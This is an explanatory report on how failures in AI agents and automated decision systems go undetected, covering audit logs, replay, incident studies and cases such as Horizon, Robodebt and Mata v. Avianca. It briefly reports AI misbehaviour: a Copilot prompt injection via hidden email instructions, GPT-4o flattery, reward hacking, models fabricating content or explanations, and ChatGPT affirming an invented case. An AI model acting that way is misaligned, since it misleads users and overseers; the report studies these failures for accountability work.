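| Each tool call and its full result | Whether the assistant received a wrong value or misused a right one |
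| The confidence score and the review threshold in force that day | Why nobody checked the refusal |
| Each approval, the approver's identity and what the approver saw | Whether a person judged the claim itself or only a summary |
| Every person or system that received the decision | Where to send a correction |

Much of this is hard to recover later because staff may have updated the document collection and the provider may have withdrawn the old version of the model.

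Even outside experts may be unable to explain a failure without such records. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The researchers could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

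Full access to the records does not guarantee an explanation. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI had all the records but could only suggest that several changes, each of which looked beneficial on its own, had combined badly.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The clerk could resubmit the claim as a test. If staff have since removed the old policy, the assistant will find the 60-day wording and accept the claim. The clerk might then wrongly conclude that the refusal was a random error.

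The same model can give a different answer from the same documents. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of hosted models varies even at a temperature of 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many requests the server handles together. A model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, repeated its runs exactly.

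A few clean reruns therefore prove little. If an error occurs in 5% of runs, ten reruns will miss it about 60% of the time. It takes 59 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Replay avoids some of these problems by using saved results in place of live ones. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that can rerun the agent's program using the saved outputs of the model and its tools. The clerk could use this to check how the insurer's software turned the refusal into an entry in the customer's file. The replay would not show what the model would have done with the new policy, because the model's answer comes from the recording.

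To test a change, an investigator has to run part of the process live. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a tool that replays chosen parts of a run from the record and executes the others with new code. For each of the six recorded failures they tried, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on code with a safeguard. The evaluation was small, and the researchers simulated the model's responses.

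For a partial replay, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) also requires a record of every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) adds that saved replies are not enough if the agent makes a different request. Given the 60-day wording, the insurer's assistant might request a plumber's report, and the original run would contain no reply to that request.

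### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking the assistant why it refused the claim produces new text, not a record of the original decision. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model performs a separate computation that starts from the answer it already gave. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses the information that led to the answer, so the model may produce a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

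A model's convincing admission of error is no more reliable as evidence. In Lee's test with handwritten exam answers, the models were told the correct matches and then had to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, referring to stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions, but it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models. Counting one word is a rough measure of self-criticism, but the result is still a reason to be wary of fluent confessions. The insurer's assistant, for example, might apologise for misreading the policy when its actual mistake was reading the wrong policy.

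### Who authorised the action and who can reverse it

A log can contain everything an engineer needs to find a bug and still not help a customer get a decision reversed. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public descriptions of agent systems and related controls (46 research papers and 17 other documents) to see whether they gave enough detail to follow an action from permission to repair.

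| What the document described | Clearly described, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring | 37 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 |
| Ways to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| Ways for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo argue that traces mainly help with debugging. A tool history may show that an agent sent a message, but not who authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. The counts cover public documents, so they do not show how many deployed systems lack these controls. A single researcher coded the documents, and many of the papers had no particular reason to discuss appeals. Another 38 documents mentioned undoing or repairing actions, but not in enough detail to count as clear.

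*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a constructed example. A firm requires a person to use a central authorisation server to approve every external email that has an attachment. An agent sends such an email, and its log contains a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server's log contains no approval. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. An auditor who read only the agent's log could easily have concluded that the email complied.

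The insurer's log has a similar gap if it shows that the 90% rule let the refusal through but doesn't record who set the rule. The clerk may also need to know who is authorized to lower the premium again.

### Detecting changes to the log

A company facing a complaint may have a reason to alter its records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that only two of the approaches it surveyed made such changes detectable. The usual method relies on hashes, short fingerprints computed from data. Each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore has operators store the latest hash in an outside system where nobody can rewrite it.

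In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a prototype that saves the proposed action, policy checks, approvals, results, sources and software versions for each event. They altered a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. With linked hashes alone, the verifier detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry was linked to it. Adding hashes of whole batches allowed the verifier to detect those changes too. To detect a second, internally consistent version of the log, it also needed batch hashes saved on a public blockchain.

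These methods can show that nobody has changed an entry since its hash was saved, but not that the entry was true. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that such protection does not automatically prove authorship, authorisation, truthfulness or correctness. The insurer could have a protected record of a wrong refusal based on an outdated policy.

An unbroken chain does not prove that the log is complete, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no gap in the chain. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write. If an insurer's mail system sent 500 refusal letters but the log contains only 497 refusals, at least three are missing.

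### Typed records of reasoning

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes storing reasoning in labelled fields, so that programs can check it before anyone acts on it. The fields include the claim, its premises, the evidence, anything missing and the verdict. Under its rule, a system may not save a memory, approve a plan or update an obligation without such a record. Corrections are added as new revisions instead of replacing the old text, and each program that acts on a record adds its own decision to it.

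For the water-damage claim, the record could list "the notice period is 30 days" and "this policy is in force" as separate premises. If there were no evidence for the second, the system could postpone the decision and name the missing item. The same record would later show that the pricing program had used the refusal, so staff would know where to send a correction.

But the checks compare fields only with one another, so a record could pass even if the assistant entered the old policy as evidence that the policy was in force. Chang and Chang acknowledge that a writer could even invent evidence that satisfies every check. They illustrate the design with a flood rescue that uses made-up numbers and leave testing to future work, so any benefit for the insurer is still hypothetical.

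### What it costs to keep the evidence

The basic records take up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype used 512 bytes per event and took a median of 48 millionths of a second, compared with 272 bytes and 20 millionths of a second for a plain log. If each of the insurer's 2,000 daily decisions involved 20 events, the records would take up about 7.5 gigabytes a year. The source documents would need extra space, because nobody can recover an old policy from its hash. The measurements come mainly from simulated work, with only 38 events from real agent runs.

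*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed how records kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. For example, a medical agent's audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. As directions for research, the paper suggests limiting access by role and disclosing only the parts that an investigation needs.

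Deleting sensitive material also removes evidence. The *aiAuthZ* system can erase the encrypted contents of old entries while keeping proof that each decision was made. Afterward, for example, a clerk could still prove that an assistant had refused a claim, but could no longer read the material behind the refusal.

The insurer cannot count on its model provider to keep a copy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which reviewed providers' documentation from May 2026, reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90. Both periods are much shorter than the seven months the customer took to complain. Some of the providers' customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider normally stores none of their data unless the law requires it. The insurer could still save its own inputs and outputs, but not reasoning that the provider never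 sent it.

Providers also differ in how much of that reasoning they release. According to Ansari, OpenAI returned only summaries, while Anthropic let customers choose the raw text, a summary or neither. Google's programming interface returned only a signature that protects the reasoning from changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues left reasoning out of their recorder, partly because of privacy and because providers' contracts may forbid storing it. The missing reasoning would matter little in the water-damage claim, where the retrieved policy explains the refusal. It would matter more if the assistant had received the 60-day wording and still refused, because the reasoning might be the only clue to the error.

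Saved evidence also has to be easy to search. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check on one destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant entry. The researchers had planted the failure and written the queries themselves, so an investigator who doesn't know what to look for may do worse.

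A log also won't shorten the detection lag if nobody reads it until a customer complains. The insurer's log would contain the old policy's version number from the first wrong refusal. A program that compared the day's log with the policy register every night could flag the document that night.

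## Incident studies of how long failures stay hidden

Few researchers have measured how long silent failures last in systems that people use every day. Wu did so for a personal assistant that has run continuously on one Mac since March 2026. The assistant collects notes and news, uses language models to look for themes in them, and messages the results to its owner. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, and by June it had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks of its rules and settings.

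### Twenty-two incidents in one assistant

Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant failed while every automated indicator looked normal, and sorted them by how each error went unnoticed.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the computer or its software | 1 | An old version of the Mac's command shell disabled a monitoring program's own alarm |
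| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Error swallowed or stripped of its cause | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Error turned into false content | 4 | A model wrote an industry analysis from error messages |
| Skipped operating step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | A new job passed its tests, but nobody added it to the schedule |

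Wu reports silent failures lasting 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant mistakenly saved some notes in HEARTBEAT.md, a filename the system reserved for a control file. Text in the file made the system instruct the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgment whenever nothing needed attention. The messaging software removed that acknowledgment before sending, so the owner received no replies.

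In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive failed because macOS blocked the scheduled job's access. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the diagnosis program recorded this as normal. Wu calls the episode both a 60-day silence and a 60-day investigation. The operators spent several weeks of it ruling out six wrong explanations, so the failure must have stayed hidden for well under 60 days.

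Wu argues that how long an error stayed hidden depended on its mechanism rather than the code's complexity. Errors inside one program tended to surface at the next run, while errors between programs, or between a program and the operating system, could stay hidden for weeks. This is plausible, but Wu gives no measure of complexity to test it against.

### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

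The false industry analysis began with a single character:

1. Text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid on its own.
2. A nightly job was looking for themes across about 290 notes. It failed on the character while writing a request to a language model, and sent an incomplete request.
3. The program that passes requests to the models rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
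4. The job's logging function wrote the message to standard output, the channel that also carried the job's results.
5. The program that had called the function captured everything on that channel and stored the error messages as findings from the notes.
6. A later model call, which was meant to combine the findings, received the error messages and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
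7. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

From the fifth step on, every program had readable text to work with, so none of them stopped.

### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into three layers. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, here the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, here the channel shared by diagnostics and results. The concealer is the gap that keeps people from noticing, here the lack of any check that the stored findings came from the notes.

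The most effective repair was a tiny change that sent diagnostics to a separate channel, which keeps error messages out of the findings whatever causes them. Wu also removed the malformed characters, but that alone would have fixed only the trigger. A timeout or a used-up quota also produces an error message, which would have entered the store in the same way.

In the water-damage claim, the new policy was the trigger. The search tool that ignored dates and the programs that reused the refusal were amplifiers, and the 90% rule was a concealer. If the insurer only deletes the old water-damage policy, the same failure can happen again the next time someone revises a policy and leaves the old version searchable.

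Wu reports that every recurrence followed a repair that fixed only the immediate trigger. In one case, the operators added a missing line to one script, and two days later an automated editing tool introduced the same omission into eight others. No error came back after the operators built a scanner to check the whole codebase for it. But the study lasted only eight weeks, so errors had little time to recur.

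The other three incidents with false content had similar amplifiers, because text meant for one purpose ended up somewhere else:

- The system saved a monitoring alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model told the owner to change a macOS security setting.
- A weekly review job failed to reach its language model. A simple backup program sent leftover headings as the review, and the status file recorded that a model had written it.
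- A digest job received a list of research papers related to the owner's project. The model inferred that the project must have released a new version and announced it, with an invented source.

The second case stretches the term "fail-plausible", because no language model wrote the false content. It shows that ordinary software can also produce a believable substitute for missing work. In the third case, the papers were real, but the model had no information about why they were there.

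### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the failures, often because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Automated tests found almost none, partly because an error that a test caught in time never became a silent incident and so was not counted. The 70% is a rough estimate from one system with an unusually attentive owner, who set aside 30 minutes a week to read its output.

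Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it also had bugs and once wrongly reported that a text had been cut off.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The 38.3% is lower than Wu's figure partly because Microsoft's records include slowdowns and failed deployments, which monitors detect more easily. When a model returned invalid output, users often had to report it.

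Some of the gap between the two kinds of service may have been temporary. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software. Those monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%), and making them more sensitive would have raised still more.

### An audit of the defences

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught each one beforehand. They would not have fully caught any of them, but would have given a partial warning for two. Wu also found that the checks added afterwards would at least partly stop the same kind of failure in 13 of the 15 cases.

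The zero is weak evidence of how well the checks worked overall, because the set excludes any failure they prevented. A more useful finding is that 12 of the 15 incidents involved something no check had ever covered, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped with those. The 13 out of 15 figure is the operators' own judgment of safeguards they had built, not a measured rate of recurrence.

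Wu and Anthropic's model Claude together built the system, wrote the incident reports and classified the failures, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent coder checked the classifications, and Wu accepts that others might disagree about whether two or three of the incidents were silent. The incident reports are public, so other researchers could reclassify them.

### Breaking a system to test its alarms

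A check that never reports a fault may be broken, or there may be no fault to report. To tell the difference, Wu's team deliberately introduced the fault that a new check was meant to catch, confirmed that the check reported it, and then removed the fault. Wu calls this sabotage validation.

During one such test, a new check passed even though the fault was there. The program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a file, but this check's code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty piece of code, which can never fail. Wu counts 67 checks with this problem in all, and the others had been passing for months.

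A check's warning also has to reach someone. When the assistant's message gateway was down for nine hours, three alarms failed. A quiet-hours filter blocked one, another only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Wu concluded that an alarm should never depend on the system it monitors. The insurer could test its nightly comparison with the policy register by adding an expired policy to a copy of the document collection and checking whether a staff member receives the alert.

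In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared safeguards by planting 23 faults in a six-component system that included a search tool and a language model. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard. Checks placed between components caught 73% of the silent failures before they reached users. One of these checks stopped the process if the retrieved documents' average similarity to the question was below 0.62.

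That check would catch a search tool that returns irrelevant documents, but it would miss the insurer's error, because the old policy is very similar to the question. The 73% applies to the faults that Paul and Nandy chose to plant in one test system. An organisation can plant only the faults it has thought of, and 12 of Wu's 15 incidents involved something nobody had thought to check.

### Bajaj's public cases

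Bajaj studied 50 incidents across organisations. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company failures, and the other 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulators' files and news reports. Bajaj classed 19 of the 36, or 53%, as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

| Where the failure arose | Public cases | Silent | Median time to detection |
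|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Connections between model and application | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

The cases in the last row are silent by definition, because Bajaj uses that row for cases in which the measurements failed. Without those five cases, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The groups are also very small. Even if all 36 cases were a random sample, the true silent share could plausibly be from about 37% to 68%.

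The cases are not a random sample, since serious failures are more likely to reach a court or a newspaper. At least one case involved software that is not AI in the usual sense, the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system. A second coder agreed with Bajaj about where the failure arose in all 20 cases that both classified, but Bajaj alone decided which cases were silent. The bibliography also needs checking, since one entry lists the identifier of Wu's paper with a different title and different authors.

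In one sample incident, which resembles the water-damage claim, a search system supplied outdated guidance on Basel III, a set of international banking rules, for 120 days before anyone noticed. Bajaj's sample list does not show whether this was a public case or a composite.

### A falling loss with wrong gradients

Bajaj's main example from training, the bug in the TRL library, affected one setting of a training method called GRPO, which rewards a model for answers that score better than its other answers to the same question. The method also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model. In Bajaj's account, the program should adjust the penalty for each token *t* by

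*r*<sub>t</sub> = (trained model's probability of the token) / (reference model's probability of the token).

The bug used the average of these ratios for every token. For example, if a sequence has three tokens with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the average is 1. The first token's penalty then has twice the weight it should have, and the third token's has two thirds. This also makes the gradients, which determine how training changes the model, wrong.

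The loss can still fall, because training reduces whatever quantity the code calculates. A falling loss therefore doesn't show that the code calculates the right quantity. The reward can also rise, because the model is still learning to produce answers that score well.

Bajaj gives no training curves from an affected run and no comparison with a corrected one, so the damage to the resulting models is unknown. The number of affected runs is also unknown. The bug is good evidence that code can contain an error even when the loss looks normal, but it does not show how common such errors are.

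Reward hacking is a more general example of the same problem. A model can learn to exploit flaws in the program that scores its answers, so its score rises while people like the answers less. Developers who watch only the score would think the model was steadily improving.

### A larger set with detection times

Paul and Nandy's set of 150 incidents is the largest of these that includes detection times. They took 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies' internal reports. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as the 12-minute average for crashes.

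One company's system gave fluent answers based on irrelevant documents for nine days. A scheduled job had rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model (which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings), but the system still used the old model for questions. The average similarity between questions and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search tool still returned the usual number of documents. The investigation began when a user complained. A similarity threshold of 0.62 would have flagged the fault on the first day.

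In Paul and Nandy's study, two researchers coded every incident separately, which is an advantage over Wu and Bajaj's study. The two reached high agreement (a kappa of 0.84), though only after two rounds of settling differences. Paul and Nandy report no median or range for the detection times, so a few incidents that went undetected for a very long time could account for much of the average. They recorded how people detected each incident but do not report how often each method succeeded.

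The silent shares of 51% and 53% are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation. Most of Bajaj's cases became public because they caused harm, while Paul and Nandy included only cases that had a documented cause and either affected users or alerted an engineer on duty. Neither set measures the share of all AI failures that are silent.

### What the public databases leave out

The main public databases are larger but less useful for measuring delay. By September 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database, which is based on published reports, had reached 1,697. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to give each incident one date, preferably that of the harmful event. It lists no field for when the incident was discovered or for who or what discovered it. Editors may explain a long gap in a note, but they don't have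 to.

A researcher could compare the incident date with the date of the first news report, but that would measure how long the public took to find out, and the company might have known for months before then. If editors cannot establish when the harm occurred, they may use the date of a lawsuit or an article as the incident date, which would make the delay look shorter than it was.

The database also normally excludes errors that had no consequences. If the insurer had found its outdated policy on the first night, before anyone relied on it, the incident would probably not qualify. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes another large collection, drawn from news articles, and acknowledges that the collection probably covers only some incidents.

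Better reporting forms already record when a failure was detected. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's template has separate dates for the start, detection and end of an incident. The paper's proposed template does too, and lets the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Wu argues that reports should also record who noticed the failure. Aviation safety reports in the United States have fields for the person or automated system that detected a problem, and when, according to the FAA's *Data Dictionary*.

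### Failures that nobody has found

Even a perfect form can record only the failures someone has discovered. Wu's assistant had run for about three months when the study ended, so no failure in the set could have stayed hidden longer than that. Any failure still hidden at that point is missing from the set.

A study that ends too early can greatly underestimate the average time it takes to find a fault. Suppose half of a system's faults take 10 days to find and the other half take 200, so the true average is 105 days. If the study ends 90 days after the system starts, researchers would see only faults from the first group and report an average of 10 days.

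## Cases in which harm revealed the error

Some failures continue for years after people have found them. Three of the best-documented examples are the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, Michigan's unemployment-fraud system MiDAS and the Australian welfare scheme known as Robodebt. All three were conventional or rule-based software, not learned models, so they are better evidence of how organisations treat a machine's output than of how AI makes mistakes. The table compares them with a learned model that hospitals used to predict sepsis and with two uses of generative AI.

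| Case | First errors | First warning | Official recognition | Scale | Who exposed it | Records that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | Before the roll-out, inside the supplier | December 2019, High Court | About 1,000 wrongful convictions | Postmasters who sued | Fault reports, but few access logs and no full count of bugs |
| MiDAS | 2013 | By 2015, in local news reports | December 2016, state review | At least 20,000 people falsely accused | Claimants, reporters and auditors | Case files and records of a data-import fault |
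| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2014, legal advice | September 2019, Solicitor-General | A$751 million in debts to repay | Recipients, their lawyers and tribunals | Legal advice, emails and drafts |
| Epic sepsis model | Unknown | June 2021, published study | None, but the developer revised the model in 2022 | 1,709 sepsis patients without an alert in one study | Outside researchers | Hospital records |
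| *Mata v. Avianca* | 1 March 2023 | 15 March 2023 | 22 June 2023, sanctions | Six invented cases in one lawsuit | Opposing lawyers | The court filings |
| Deloitte Australia report | July 2025 | August 2025 | October 2025, corrected version | One government report | An academic reader | Both versions of the report |

### Horizon: one shortfall, two possible causes

Post Office branches began using Horizon, which came from a company that is now part of Fujitsu, in about September 1999. At the end of each trading period of four or five weeks, the postmaster compares the cash in the branch with Horizon's figure:

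shortfall = cash that Horizon expects − cash counted.

If a fault in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, overstated the cash a branch should hold by £100, the branch showed the same shortfall as if someone had stolen £100. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as real losses and held postmasters liable for them. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters in England and Wales, using Horizon's data as proof.

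Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court ruling on the system's reliability, describes a fault from June 2017:

1. A clerk began a £100 top-up of a customer's postal account.
2. The request timed out, and the screen showed that the top-up had failed.
3. About five seconds later, the screen showed that it had succeeded, so the clerk took the customer's £100.
4. The customer checked the balance and found that the money had not arrived.
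5. The clerk repeated the top-up, this time successfully, and Horizon charged the branch £200.

The log contained both the timeout and the failure message, but Fujitsu's note on the fault still gave "a user error" as a possible cause. Fraser found that this suggestion had no foundation.

Fraser found about 30 bugs that could have affected branch accounts. The Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence that at least 12 bugs had caused lasting discrepancies. Horizon did not alert postmasters to these bugs, and some went undiscovered for years. The appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019), dates the effects of one bug to 2000–2010 and of another to 2010–2015.

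But people knew early on that Horizon could be wrong. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025) to its final report, some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that the system could show false losses. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had it. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven postmasters' stories in 2009, as it recalls in *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In 2015 the Post Office still said there was no evidence of computer faults causing money to go missing, a claim Fraser found to be factually incorrect.

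Doubled amounts kept appearing in Post Office branch accounts. In May 2000, a discrepancy of £6,343.07 in a branch's accounts doubled to £12,686.14. In May 2018, an internal Post Office document listed three deliveries of foreign currency whose value had doubled when branches booked them in, one from £6,219.81 to £12,439.62. These errors may have had different causes, but an organisation that counted such reports would have had a reason to look for a connection.

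The surviving records were enough to prove that Horizon made errors, but Fraser could not calculate how often bugs had affected accounts, because Fujitsu had no full and accurate record of the bugs that postmasters' complaints had uncovered. Figures for the Post Office's corrections to branch accounts were also missing for most of the system's life. Until 2012, Fujitsu's support staff had far wider powers to change data than they were supposed to, and logs of how they used those powers were lacking.

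The inquiry found in its first volume that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had taken their own lives as a result of what they suffered (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). By the end of July 2026, more than 13,300 claimants had received about £1.67 billion, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

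### MiDAS: nine wrong accusations in ten

Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties, and for nearly two years the system decided many cases without active human oversight. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review later found 93% of the computer's determinations were wrong. At least 20,000 people were falsely accused. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without enough information to judge them.

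An error rate of 93% is easy to detect. A competent reviewer who opened ten of the accusations would expect about nine to be wrong. Even a reviewer who recognised only 30% of errors would, on average, catch the first one by the fourth file. The blindness was incidental, in Bajaj's terms, because nobody had set up such a check.

Decisions that involved staff were also often wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 more cases that the computer had flagged and staff had worked on to some extent. The agency reversed 6,872 (47.5%) of the first 14,454 it reviewed. That is about half the error rate of the fully automatic decisions, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure the effect of involving staff. In 72% of the reversals,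 the agency had originally averaged the person's wages, so staff had been relying on the same faulty calculation.

The accused also had difficulty objecting. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that inadequate notices prevented people from appealing in time. A lack of appeals would therefore have been poor evidence that the accusations were accurate.

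The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 16 months before the 93% figure became public. In 2022 the state settled a class action for $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Robodebt: a warning before the first debt

Robodebt also averaged people's income, to find those who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a program spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the person had to provide evidence that the reported figure was right. Those who could not received a demand for repayment.

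Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and reports no income while receiving benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The program averages the A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and infers that the person hid that amount in each of the last 13. This inference is false even though the tax record and all the person's reports are correct. Averaging works for someone with a steady wage, so a trial on steady earners would not have revealed the error.

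LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that in November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, apparently did not receive this advice at the time. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they were preparing the proposal.

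By the end of 2016, the public was criticising the scheme's accuracy, and the Ombudsman investigated. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, and it continued. The commission later found that a second official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had therefore endorsed the scheme on incomplete evidence, much as AI judges approved outdated documents when their amendment record was incomplete.

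Numerous first-level tribunal decisions rejected Robodebt's income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department went on averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level decisions and that the welfare agency bring important ones to senior officials' attention. It also called for better ways for front-line staff to report problems. Without such measures, a tribunal can correct one debt while the agency keeps using the rule that produced it.

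The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal*.

### Undetected errors and dismissed ones

The time that an error stays in use has two parts:

time in use = detection lag + response delay.

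The response delay runs from when someone able to act recognises the error until the organisation stops relying on it. Harm can grow during both the detection lag and the response delay, but different measures shorten them. Better monitoring can reduce the detection lag. It does little when the organisation has dismissed an error that people reported.

The November 2014 advice on Robodebt came before the first debt. If the department's lawyers count as able to act, there was no detection lag, and the scheme's entire life was response delay. Horizon is harder to classify. Some of its bugs went undetected for years, but people knew before the roll-out that it could create false losses, and the Post Office disputed this for two decades.

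Postmasters could make keying mistakes, and some might steal, so a single unexplained shortfall was weak evidence of a bug. But the Post Office could have compared complaints across branches, where people who had never met were describing the same symptoms. An organisation that judges each complaint separately may find a plausible human mistake behind every one.

The sepsis model is a clearer case of an error that nobody had detected. The medical software company Epic sold it to give hospital staff early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they had tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model raised no alert in 1,709 of those, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, only about 12% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC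 was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

When the model misses a case of sepsis, the screen looks the same as it would for a patient without sepsis, so no one sees anything to complain about. Doctors who recognise the illness themselves treat it without learning that the model failed, and patients have no way to know that an alert should have appeared. The researchers could measure the misses only by comparing the model's scores with each patient's outcome. They counted missed warnings, not deaths or injuries that the model caused. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

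### When an opponent checks

Errors come to light much sooner when someone has a reason to look for them and an easy way to do so. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit over an airline passenger's injury, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lawyers' review, which could not distinguish a real case name from a false one. The airline's lawyers searched for the cases and told the court two weeks after the filing that they could not find most of them.

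Even then, the response was slow. The court ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000 in June 2023, less than four months after the original brief.

The mistake soon became common. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court cases involving AI-invented material. It can include only the filings that somebody caught. An opponent with no lawyer, or a busy judge in an uncontested case, may never look up the citations.

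The Horizon cases show that an error can survive in court even when the other side has every reason to challenge the evidence. A lawyer can check a citation in minutes, but a postmaster prosecuted by the Post Office needed Fujitsu's fault reports, which were not public, and an expert to interpret them. The 555 people in the group lawsuit eventually obtained both. According to Computer Weekly, the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame. A single postmaster with a shortfall of a few thousand pounds could not have fought such a case.

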